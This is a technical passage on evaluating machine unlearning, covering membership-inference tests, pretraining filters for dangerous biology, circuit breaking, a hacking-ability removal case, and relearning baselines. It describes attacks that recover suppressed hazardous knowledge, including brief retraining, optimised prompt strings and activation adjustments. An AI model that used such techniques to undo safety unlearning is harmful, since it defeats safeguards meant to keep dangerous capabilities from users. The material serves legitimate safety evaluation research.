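The results also varied between forgotten images, and unlearning made some of them easier to identify. Averaging over a random forget set can miss these cases. RULI, an evaluation framework from 2025, addresses this by choosing vulnerable examples for the test. Its scores are more informative about the people most at risk, but they don't estimate how exposed a typical person is. An AUC for vulnerable examples therefore measures something different from an AUC for random ones.

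### When the references differ from the target

All of these tests assume that the reference models behave as the target would have if trained with and without x. Carlini and colleagues found that the references can train on entirely different data from the target, provided it comes from the same source. A different training recipe is more of a problem. In the invented example, models trained without the hard image score −1.0 on average. If the target's developer used a better recipe, with which such models average 0, a typical non-member would get a likelihood ratio of e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the tester would mistake the effect of the better recipe for evidence of training on the image.

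A subtler mismatch arises when the reference models share a limited pool of data. Researchers usually train each model on a random half of one dataset, so any two models have about half of their training examples in common. Jälkö and colleagues point out that this makes their scores vary less than those of models trained on independent samples. With N examples drawn from a pool of N₊, the variance shrinks by roughly this factor:

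f = 1 − N/N₊

With random halves, f is 0.5, and the two Gaussians look narrower than they should, which makes them look easier to tell apart. The easy image above, with means of 2.0 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.5, would have an AUC of 0.92. If those standard deviations came from random halves, the corrected ones would be 0.71, and the AUC would fall to 0.84.

In experiments on census records and medical images, Jälkö and colleagues confirmed that the uncorrected AUC was too high, and that the error grew with the share of the pool each model used. Dividing the variance by f sometimes overcorrected, because some of the variance comes from the training algorithm rather than the choice of data. Measuring the variance at two pool sizes and separating these two sources worked better. Carlini and colleagues and both studies by Hayes and colleagues trained each model on a random half of the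 pool, so their figures may somewhat overestimate the results for models trained on fresh data. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect for language models.

Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% for one example requires thousands of models, so researchers usually pool the likelihood ratios of all examples and apply one cut-off. The false-positive rate is then correct only on average across examples. At a cut-off of 10, the test would wrongly flag about 1.6% of never-trained models on the easy image, but practically none on an image whose two means differ by only 0.1.

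Jälkö and colleagues suggest rescaling each score before pooling:

z = ± (s − μ_out) / σ_out

The sign is positive if training raises the score and negative if it lowers it. Scores from never-trained models then have the same distribution for every example, so a cut-off of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% on all of them. The easy image scores 0 on this scale and the hard one 2.8. In the experiments, pooling without this step overstated the average true-positive rate, while pooling with it needed only 64 models to come close to the result from 4,096.

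The scores may also not follow a Gaussian distribution. Hayes and colleagues (2024) constructed a case in which the scores of unlearned models formed two separate humps, with nearly the same overall mean and variance as the single hump of the never-trained models. U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%, while a version that followed the actual shape of the scores reached nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the accuracies were 50.1% and 55.6%. An evaluator who gets a result near 50% should therefore plot the scores before concluding that the two groups are the same.

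### A re-examination with better-trained models

Most of the early evidence for LiRA came from models that were far more confident on their training data than on new data. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on models trained more as a careful developer would train them. They first added standard techniques against overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images and switching off some of the network's units during training. They then added transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large general dataset.

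At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, these changes reduced the share of CIFAR-10 members that the attack identified from 10.3% to 2.7%, and then to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1%, and then to 97.0%. On CIFAR-100, the share of members identified fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, and then to 2.4%.

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated LiRA's effectiveness. Their results show at least as clearly that some models leak less about their training data than others. The original CIFAR-10 model's average loss was 71 times higher on test images than on training images, and the new techniques reduced this ratio to below 2. Across 41 configurations, models with a higher ratio were consistently easier to attack. The final version used a different network as well as transfer learning, and the researchers did not test how much it leaked about the general dataset it was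 pretrained on.

Jebreel and colleagues also took the attacker's cut-off from the reference models. Researchers commonly choose it after looking at the target's scores on known members and non-members, which a real attacker cannot do. With the techniques against overfitting in place, a cut-off meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001% on CIFAR-10 gave 0.033% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.466%.

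Much of that instability comes from aiming for such a low rate. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of those is a quarter of an image. The cut-off therefore depends on the one or two highest-scoring non-members, which change from model to model. Using one standard deviation for all images, instead of a separate estimate for each image, lowered the average rate to 0.002%.

### Which examples the attack flags

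A developer might use LiRA to find the most exposed people in a dataset and protect them, in which case the people it flags should not depend much on the seed. Jebreel and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the seed. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 different images across the runs, but only 367 of them (7.6%) were flagged in every run. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share flagged in every run was 15.2%.

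These percentages make the lists look less consistent than they are, because the overlap of 12 lists can only shrink as more lists are added. Any two lists shared 954 images on average, about half of the images that appeared on either list. The lists averaged around 1,550 images out of 50,000, so two random lists of that size would share about 48, and 12 random lists would almost certainly share none. Some images are clearly more exposed than others across runs, but a single run doesn't identify them reliably.

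The full ranking of the images was more stable across runs than the list of the top 1%. When Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 images by how far apart the two groups' likelihood ratios were, the rank correlation between runs averaged 0.83. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in some run were still in the top 6%. A developer who wants to protect the 500 most exposed people would do better to protect the top 3,000 from one run, or to combine several runs, than to rely on one run's top 500.

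Hayes and colleagues (2025) found similar instability in language models. For each text, they attacked 64 models that had trained on it and recorded the probability LiRA assigned to the text being a member. The probability averaged 0.543 across texts, with a typical standard deviation of 0.143 between models. For many texts, LiRA's classification could therefore change with the order of the training data. Longer texts and texts seen late in training tended to be easier to identify.

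### How many of the candidates are members

The true-positive and false-positive rates do not tell a tester how likely an accusation is to be right. That also depends on the prior, the share of candidates who are members. If π is the prior, the share of accusations that are correct, known as the precision, is:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a tester applies it to 100,000 people. If half of them are members, the attack flags 500 members and 50 non-members, so 91% of the people it flags are members. If only 1% of them are members, the same attack, with the same error rates, flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so only 9% of the people it flags are members.

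The likelihood ratio needs the same adjustment. The hard image's ratio of 49 means a 98% chance of membership if half the candidates are members, but only 33% if one in a hundred is.

Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, which suits a game with a fair coin but not a search for one hospital's patients among a city's population. Jebreel and colleagues calculated the precision for several priors on CIFAR-10, using cut-offs from the reference models and aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

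| Training | Half are members | One in ten | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| With techniques against overfitting | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| With transfer learning as well | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

The language model results look much less alarming after this adjustment. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were members, but so were half of all the candidates. If 1% of the candidates had been members and the attack's error rates had stayed the same, about 2.4% of the texts scoring above the same cut-off would have been members.

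The prior matters less to an unlearning evaluator, who knows what is in the forget set and only wants to know whether unlearned and never-trained models differ, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the result as evidence that a developer trained on a particular book. Even a result with low precision can do harm, for example if an insurer learns from it that a person's chance of being in a medical dataset is 9% instead of 1%.

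### Exposure depends on the rest of the data

A person's exposure also depends on who else is in the training data. Suppose a dataset contains three similar photographs of a rare bird. A model that never trained on one of them can still recognise it from the other two, so training on it changes little. If the owners of the other two have them deleted, the third becomes an outlier, like the hard image, and a model that trained on it will stand out from one that did not.

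In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and others described the privacy onion effect, in which protecting the most exposed examples can leave others more exposed, much as peeling an onion uncovers the next layer. Hayes and colleagues (2024) compare this effect to the way unlearning made retained images easier to identify.

For a developer who handles deletion requests over months or years, a test result from before a deletion may therefore not hold afterwards. The same effect also complicates the reference population. If the reference models train on random halves of the data, some have both of the similar bird photographs, some have one and some have neither. Their scores on the third photograph are then a mixture, which may not fit a Gaussian well and may describe none of the developer's models. A more relevant population would vary only that photograph and the seed and keep the rest of the training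 data fixed, but the tester would then need new models for every example.

### The cost of a population

Jebreel and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train 256 reference models for CIFAR-10, compared with 7 minutes for a single model. That is feasible for an academic group. The largest language model in Hayes and colleagues (2025) has only a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It was trained on about 20 billion tokens, so 128 reference models of that size would process about 2.6 trillion tokens in total.

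Testers with less compute can use RMIA, an attack that also compares each example with a large set of other texts. On the 140-million-parameter model, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 with four references, compared with 0.594 for LiRA. With 64 references, LiRA did better, with 0.678 compared with 0.658 for RMIA. A population of reference models is much more practical for fine-tuning, because every reference can start from the same pretrained model, as in the PaLM 2 experiment. However, testers can only use those references to measure the effect of the fine-tuning data, because they all share what the model learned in pretraining.

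## Models pretrained without dangerous text as the comparison

Reference models that start from one pretrained model cannot show how that model would behave if its training data had contained no virology. That requires pretraining a model from scratch on a corpus without the subject. This filtered model is the counterfactual for a whole subject, just as a retrained model is for a list of documents. A developer who deletes one customer's photographs knows which files to leave out, but there is no such list for dangerous biology. It is scattered across hundreds of millions of web pages, so in practice the forget set is whatever the filter catches.

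O'Brien and colleagues, who made the cleaner versions of WMDP's biology test, studied whether filtering pretraining data is a good safeguard. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models with the same architecture and number of tokens but different data filtering. They released the models, so unlearning researchers can apply a method to the unfiltered one and compare the result with the filtered ones.

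### How the filtered models were trained

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The main phase used 500 billion tokens of English web pages, about 410 million documents. The second phase, called annealing, used 50 billion tokens, half from new web pages and half from instructions, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would have some dangerous knowledge to compare against, and trained only until that model passed 50% on the full biology test. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The compute for all the pretraining runs cost up to $476,000.

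The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 blocklisted technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers in WMDP's biology forget corpus. The second runs a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, on the flagged documents and clears those it classifies as harmless.

The "strong" filter uses only the blocklist and drops everything it flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in annealing. The "weak" filter does the same in the main phase but uses both stages in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues also tried the two remaining combinations:

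| Filter in main phase | Filter in annealing | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist (strong) | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist (weak) | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

They report slightly different robust scores for the same models elsewhere, such as 43.2% for the unfiltered one.

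### What a model scores without the dangerous text

On the cloze version, where the model never sees the options together, random guessing has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and all four filtered models score within 1.4 standard errors of the 25% expected by chance. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they score six to eight standard errors above it. Used alone, the cloze test would lead an evaluator to conclude that the filtered models had learned nothing about the subject, while the multiple-choice test would lead to the opposite conclusion.

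The answer options probably explain much of the disagreement, since Llama 3.3 70B does about as well on the robust subset when it sees only the options as the filtered models do when they also see the questions. Ordinary biology left in the corpus may help too, since a model can use it to reject an implausible option even if it couldn't produce the right answer unaided. Either way, a model of this size and training gets about 35% on the robust subset without the removed text, so 35% is a better baseline for unlearning than 25%. The removed text accounts for about eight of the 18 points the unfiltered model scores above chance on the robust subset, and for all 11 of the points it scores above chance on the cloze version.

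The unfiltered model scored 73.3% on the 405 shortcut questions, which three larger models had answered from the options alone. The strongly filtered model scored 49.1% and the weakly filtered one 56.8%. This drop of 17 to 24 points is less expected, because filtering should have made little difference if anyone could answer these questions by spotting clues. Recognising the clues may take some familiarity with biological language, as the experiment with false papers suggested. The questions may also cover better-known facts, which the unfiltered model had learned.

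Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not explain the gap of just under ten points between the weakly filtered and unfiltered models. Filtering could have removed practice with such questions along with the biology, but when O'Brien and colleagues gave both models the same extra practice, each gained about two points and the gap stayed the same.

Each row of the table is a single training run. The four filtered models' scores have a standard deviation of about one point on each test, which is small compared with the gap to the unfiltered model. But the filtered models differ in their filters as well as in random details of training, and nobody repeated the unfiltered run to see how much its score varies.

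### When circuit breaking scores lower than ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking adds small sets of weights at several layers and trains them. When the model reads text from the forget corpus, the added weights push its internal activations in a direction unrelated to the original one. On harmless text, they keep the activations unchanged. One variant also trains the model against deliberate disturbances to its activations, to make the knowledge harder to recover.

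Applied to the unfiltered model, circuit breaking gave a lower score than filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions and a slightly higher one on the cloze version. Circuit breaking is the better method if the baseline is the multiple-choice chance rate, but it went too far if the baseline is the filtered models' score. It also interfered with whatever lets a model without the dangerous knowledge reach 35%, whether that is general biology knowledge or the ability to use clues in the questions.

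That suggests suppression but doesn't prove it. The score would also fall below the filtered models' if a method destroyed the dangerous knowledge and damaged related abilities too. Two further experiments help tell these possibilities apart.

In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to dangerous biology. The circuit-broken models' biology scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles can't have taught the answers, because the filtered models trained on them too and did not improve. The knowledge must have survived circuit breaking, and a little unrelated training was enough to undo the suppression.

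The other experiment supplied the answers in the prompt. It used the 1,000 questions written by Claude, each based on the abstract of a paper in the forget corpus and meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well, but circuit-broken models often failed to give the answer. This also happened when O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to models that were already filtered, which had little dangerous knowledge to suppress. Circuit breaking must therefore disrupt how the model handles the subject, and not only its stored facts.

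That disruption is useful to a developer who wants a safe product. A filtered model connected to a search engine can look up what it never learned, and circuit breaking makes it harder for the model to use what it finds. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also withstood some attacks better than either method alone. None of the models resisted an attacker who both trained them on the forget corpus and put the abstract in the prompt.

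The filtered models are also useful for judging attacks. One attack adjusts a model's internal activations until it answers 32 practice questions correctly, then applies the same adjustment to new questions. It was surprisingly effective on filtered models in the multiple-choice test but not in the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The rise in a filtered model's score shows how much an unlearned model's score would rise under the same attack without any hidden knowledge. Without this comparison, an evaluator might attribute the unlearned model's whole rise to knowledge the attack had uncovered.

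The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on the forget corpus for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much training as the safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Retraining tests need their own controls to be interpreted.

### Missed documents and lost harmless ones

A filtered model is a fair counterfactual only if the filter removes the right text. O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on about 30,000 held-out documents, including web pages that another language model had labelled. The blocklist caught 98.2% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous.

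Precision on the real corpus was probably even lower. One version of the two-stage filter removed only documents that the classifier rated as more likely dangerous than not. It removed 0.94% of the main-phase documents, while the blocklist alone removed 8.42%. If the classifier was right, about nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed were harmless. A sample of the blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly", "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so an ordinary article about Covid vaccines could easily contain two terms and be removed.

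The same figures give a rough estimate of how many dangerous documents the filter missed. If the 0.94% were the dangerous documents that the blocklist caught, there were about 3.9 million of them. A miss rate of 1.8% would then leave some 70,000 in the training data, nearly three times the number of papers in the forget corpus. The true number could be much higher, because the blocklist's terms came from the same collection of papers as many of the test documents. The cloze scores suggest that the models learned little from the missed documents that the test can detect.

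Losing harmless text has the opposite effect. It can lower the filtered model's score, and so exaggerate how much a model learns from the dangerous text. The model with two-stage filtering throughout kept more harmless documents than the one with the blocklist throughout, yet their scores in the table are within 1.3 points of each other on both biology tests. The loss of harmless text therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

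A less obvious problem is how the removed text is replaced. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones needed other text to fill the gap, and some of it came from repeating documents. In the weak filter's annealing phase, O'Brien and colleagues replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. That model was therefore trained on extra harmless biology. Its scores reflect the effect of replacing dangerous science with safe science, which is slightly different from the effect of only leaving the dangerous science out. Either is acceptable, but a report that uses a filtered model as a baseline should specify which was done.

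### How much the choice of filter matters

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured how much two filtered models can differ when both have supposedly never learned a subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. One filter removed whole documents, while the other filtered individual tokens, either replacing them with a placeholder or letting the model read them without learning to predict them.

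They expressed the results as a loss of training compute. When they filtered documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. When they replaced tokens, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both models would count as "pretrained without medicine", but their compute losses differ by a factor of more than 200.

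The larger figure, a factor of 7,000, calls for some caution because the models in the study spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so it relies on extending a trend line below the smallest model. Predicting medical text is also a severe test for a model never trained on medical words, and may exaggerate how little the model knows. However, the filtered models scored around chance on questions from two medical licensing and entrance exams, and on a set of common health questions the token-filtered models gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one.

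Token filtering was also more precise. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on corpora from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. Classification errors weakened the filters, but a poor classifier could still work well if it removed text more readily and the model had enough pretraining compute. Such a filter also removes more harmless text, so the resulting baseline has little dangerous knowledge but is less certain to match the model being evaluated in everything else.

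Cloud and colleagues (2024) and Shilov and colleagues (2025) propose another approach, gradient routing, which tries to confine what a model learns about a subject to one part of the network during training. Rathi and Radford note that it should in principle tolerate labelling errors better, because the model can learn to sort unlabelled text itself. If gradient routing works, a developer could delete the part that learned the subject and get a comparison model from the same training run. The rest of the network would still have developed alongside the deleted part, so it would not be quite the same as a model never trained on the text.

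### Knowledge from innocent text

Even a perfect filter leaves a model with some ability in the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short quotations scattered through them. A model can also work out facts about a dangerous virus from general virology.

Stray sentences from the removed subject are errors in the baseline, since the model was not supposed to see them. Facts that a model infers from ordinary biology belong in the baseline, because a model trained on ordinary biology will always be able to infer them.

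How much a model infers presumably depends on how capable it is, so we can't assume that a 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores apply to a much larger one. Rathi and Radford found that the gap in medical ability between filtered and unfiltered models widened as compute increased. That is encouraging for filtering as a safeguard, but it also means that the gap measured in a small pair of models may differ from the gap in a large pair.

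Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for habits. Two groups that filtered out toxic or harmful text found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request can emerge without any particular text. If so, a model pretrained without toxic text can still behave toxically, which makes it a poor baseline for the absence of toxicity. By contrast, Rathi and Radford's models, which were pretrained with medical tokens filtered out, learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

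### Kimi K3.1 Pro and three possible baselines

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model with some of its hacking ability deliberately removed, and published a comparison with a version that kept it. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more compute spent on post-training, the stage after pretraining.

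*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of why the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, an intermediate phase, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

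Moonshot then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Random guessing would score practically zero. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other models on the same test:

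| Model | Tasks solved | Released K3.1 Pro (81.0%) by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

Reuters' headline, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), is based on the first comparison. An equally accurate headline based on the last comparison could have said that the new model solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as the old one.

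The version with the security data is the right baseline for measuring what the removal achieved, because the two models otherwise had the same training, as far as Moonshot describes it. K3 is the right baseline for measuring how much more hacking ability the new release gives the public, but not for measuring the effect of the removal, because K3.1 Pro also had far more training of other kinds. The version with the security data scored 57 points higher than K3, and leaving the data out prevented only about a sixth of that rise. Most of the new ability apparently came from general coding practice, or from security material that Moonshot missed.

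Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, so DeepSeek's model is the relevant comparison. Compared with that model, Moonshot's release narrowly meets the aim.

Even the 9.5-point effect may be uncertain, because the test may have had only 21 tasks. All four scores match 19, 18, 17 and 7 successes out of 21, though a larger multiple of 21 tasks would also fit. If there were only 21, the removal changed the score by two tasks and DeepSeek led by one, and either difference could easily be luck. The gap between K3 and K3.1 Pro would be ten tasks, which is much less likely to be chance.

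None of these models is a filtered model in the sense of O'Brien and colleagues. Moonshot removed security data only from the later stages, so both versions of K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Measuring the effect of removing the whole subject would require pretraining a new model of nearly 3 trillion parameters without the cyberattack material, then giving it the same post-training. That model could score far below 81%, or close to it if skill at exploiting software comes mostly from understanding code.

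## Relearning tests and their control models

A never-trained model also serves as the control for relearning tests, which train an unlearned model a little further and measure how much of the removed knowledge comes back. If answers come back after training that was too short or too far from the subject to teach them, unlearning must have only suppressed them.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran a relearning test on Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. RMU had cut the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five samples raised it to 62.4%.

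Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, quote this example but describe the five samples as coming from the retain set. The original table lists them as forget-set samples, which makes the result weaker evidence, because documents about dangerous biology might contain some of the answers. But Łucki and colleagues also trained the model on ten retain-set samples, and its accuracy rose to 61.6%. This recovered 92% of the 34.5 points that RMU had removed, or about 400 more correct answers. Ten samples of harmless text could hardly have taught the model that many facts about dangerous biology.

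The control for RMU was a model given ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions and isn't meant to remove knowledge. The same ten samples raised the safety-trained model's score from 27.9% to 57.0%. RMU was therefore at least as easy to undo as refusal training.

### What the new training can teach

A rise in the score is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the score of a model without that knowledge would not have risen too. Feng and colleagues tested this with Phi-1.5, a small language model that could not have known anything about TOFU's invented authors because it was released before the TOFU data existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on others they had held back. Its accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points, judging by the scale of their graph,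 which runs from 47.5% to 60%.

The experiment is clean only if it split the questions by author. Each author has ten questions, so a random draw of 500 would have put at least one question about roughly 94% of the authors in the training data, and the model could have learned facts about the authors it was tested on. If the split was by author, the model presumably learned how the quiz works, including the kinds of clues in the answer options that let other models do well on TOFU without training on it.

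A ten-point rise is too small to explain the RMU model's recovery of more than 30 points on a different test, but it is enough to make a perfectly unlearned model appear to still contain the knowledge.

Relearning results also depend on the format of the training data and the scoring method. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually needed fewer samples when the new training data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. Relearning restored the original accuracy when they scored models by the answer letter they favoured, but not when they scored them by the probability they gave to the text of each answer, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Some of what relearning restores on a multiple-choice test may therefore be the ability to choose letters.

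### How much a prompt can carry

Evaluators can also look for hidden knowledge without changing the model's weights. They use an automated search to find a string of text that helps the model answer correctly when placed before each question. Łucki and colleagues found a string that raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

Feng and colleagues argue that the string might have supplied the answers itself. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so picking one of four options takes two bits. They compare the information in the correct answers with the most that a 100-token string can hold, given a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens:

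answers: 1,300 × log₂4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

string: 100 × log₂32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The first figure is too high, because a model that guesses when unsure needs to know only 40% of the answers to score 55%, which takes about 1,040 bits. The lower figure strengthens the argument that the string can hold enough information.

However, 1,500 bits is only the most the string could hold. Łucki and colleagues ran the search on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, so the string could not have stored the answers to the other 1,267. It could have conveyed a general rule, which takes far less information. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on this test, so a string that made the model favour longer options would account for much of the rise.

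Another experiment by Feng and colleagues fits this explanation. They used seven biology questions and a copy of Llama 3.2 1B overtrained on the test to find a string, then gave that string to the ordinary model. Its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although it had not undergone unlearning. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string may also have improved the model's test-taking or its use of what it already knew. In all three cases, a rise of this size in an unlearned model would not show that unlearning had failed.

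Such tricks are harder with written answers. When the RMU model had to write out its answers, the string raised its accuracy from 10.6% to 26.3%, compared with 59.7% for the original model. The string therefore recovered about 32% of the lost accuracy, compared with 70% in multiple choice. The written result still suggests that some knowledge survived, but much less than the multiple-choice result suggests.

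Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may put into a model. Nobody has a good way to measure that information yet. Where a never-trained model exists, evaluators can apply the test's training or prompt to it and measure the effect directly.

### Subtracting the never-trained model's gain

The remedy is to calculate a difference of differences:

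excess gain = (unlearned model's score after − before) − (never-trained model's score after − before)

The second bracket estimates how much a model with nothing to recover learns from the new data. Whatever is left after subtracting it is evidence of knowledge that survived unlearning. Both models must get the same data and the same amount of training, as in the tests in *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) of models that handle both images and text.

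Hu and colleagues used this control for SHRED, their unlearning method, on TOFU. The forget set was a tenth of the benchmark, or 400 questions. After unlearning, they trained each model on 40 of those questions for 200 steps, and did the same with a model that had never trained on the forget set. The score is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answers in the forget set:

| Model | Gain | Excess gain | Share of gain that is excess |
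|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 | 67% |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 | 89% |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 | 93% |

The new data account for a third of SHRED's gain but very little of the gains for NPO and RMU, so the control changes the assessment of SHRED most. Even SHRED left some knowledge in the model if its gain exceeds the control's by more than the variation between runs. If each gain had a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, the difference between a method's gain and the control's would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. SHRED's difference of 0.10 would then be suggestive, while the differences for NPO and RMU would be far too large to attribute to chance.

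If the test included the 40 training questions, memorising them perfectly could raise the average by up to 0.10. Testing only the other 360 would show more clearly whether the model had recovered knowledge that was not in the new data.

The models in this test also seem to differ from those in the paper's main comparison. Hu and colleagues report that the NPO and RMU models both started near zero, but RMU's probability in their main results is 0.82, which could not rise by 0.67. The relearning and main figures for RMU should not be combined as if they came from one model.

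*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) divides the never-trained model's gain by the unlearned model's instead of subtracting one from the other. The ratio is 0.33 for SHRED, 0.11 for NPO and 0.07 for RMU, where 1 means the two models gained equally. The paper uses this ratio to judge how reliable different measures of unlearning are, and caps it at 1, so it cannot show when an unlearned model relearns more slowly than a never-trained one. The ratio also becomes erratic when either gain is close to zero.

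The choice of denominator should depend on the question. The "recovery rate" in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* divides one unlearned model's gain by another's. This shows which method resists relearning better, but both models could still retain most of what they were supposed to forget.

### Choosing the data for relearning

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, retrained TOFU models on the retain set, the forget set, or both. Their score, extraction strength, measures how much of an answer a model can complete word for word after seeing the start of it. Subtracting the never-trained model's gain from their results for a model with a billion parameters gives:

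| Method | General ability before relearning | Excess gain, retain data | Excess gain, forget data | Excess gain, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.050 | 0.308 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.198 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.308 | 0.298 | 0.630 |
| FRP | 0.384 | 0.025 | −0.002 | 0.042 |

FRP, the paper's own method, is shown here in its most aggressive version. It zeroes the weights that matter most for the forget set relative to the retain set. After relearning on forget data alone, the FRP model looks no different from the never-trained model, whose general ability is 0.596. When relearning uses both forget and retain data, it slightly exceeds the never-trained model.

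The model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered four times as much forgotten knowledge from training on the retain set as from training on the forget set, even though only the forget set contains the answers. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the model. Training on the retain set restored its general ability to 0.598, which apparently restored the forgotten answers too. After training on the forget set alone, general ability reached only 0.359, so the model probably still couldn't use much of the knowledge that had survived unlearning.

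The never-trained model gained at most 0.017 in these tests, far less than Phi-1.5 seems to have gained on the TOFU quiz. Word-for-word answers are harder to produce from clues than quiz answers are. The never-trained model had also been trained beforehand on TOFU's retain set, which has questions in the same style, whereas the quiz was new to Phi-1.5. A good control should match the unlearned model in everything, including practice with the format, except training on the forget set.

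*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared two kinds of apparently harmless training data, one similar in sentence structure to the forgotten texts and the other similar to the test questions. The first restored nearly all the forgotten information after about 24 training steps, while the second had a much weaker effect. A model may therefore pass a relearning test with one harmless dataset and fail with another.

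Evaluators can also retrain a model on part of the forgotten material and test it on the rest. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. The recovery is small, and a never-trained model given the same two topics might also have answered some of the nine.

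### When a small gain means failure

A model can show a small gain in a relearning test because it never forgot anything and has nothing to regain, or because it is too damaged to learn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found both among 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to forget the WMDP subjects. Versions that unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing, and so did versions whose general behaviour had collapsed. The RMU version still worked and regained 27 percentage points, so ranking the methods by gain alone would have put RMU behind the methods that failed.

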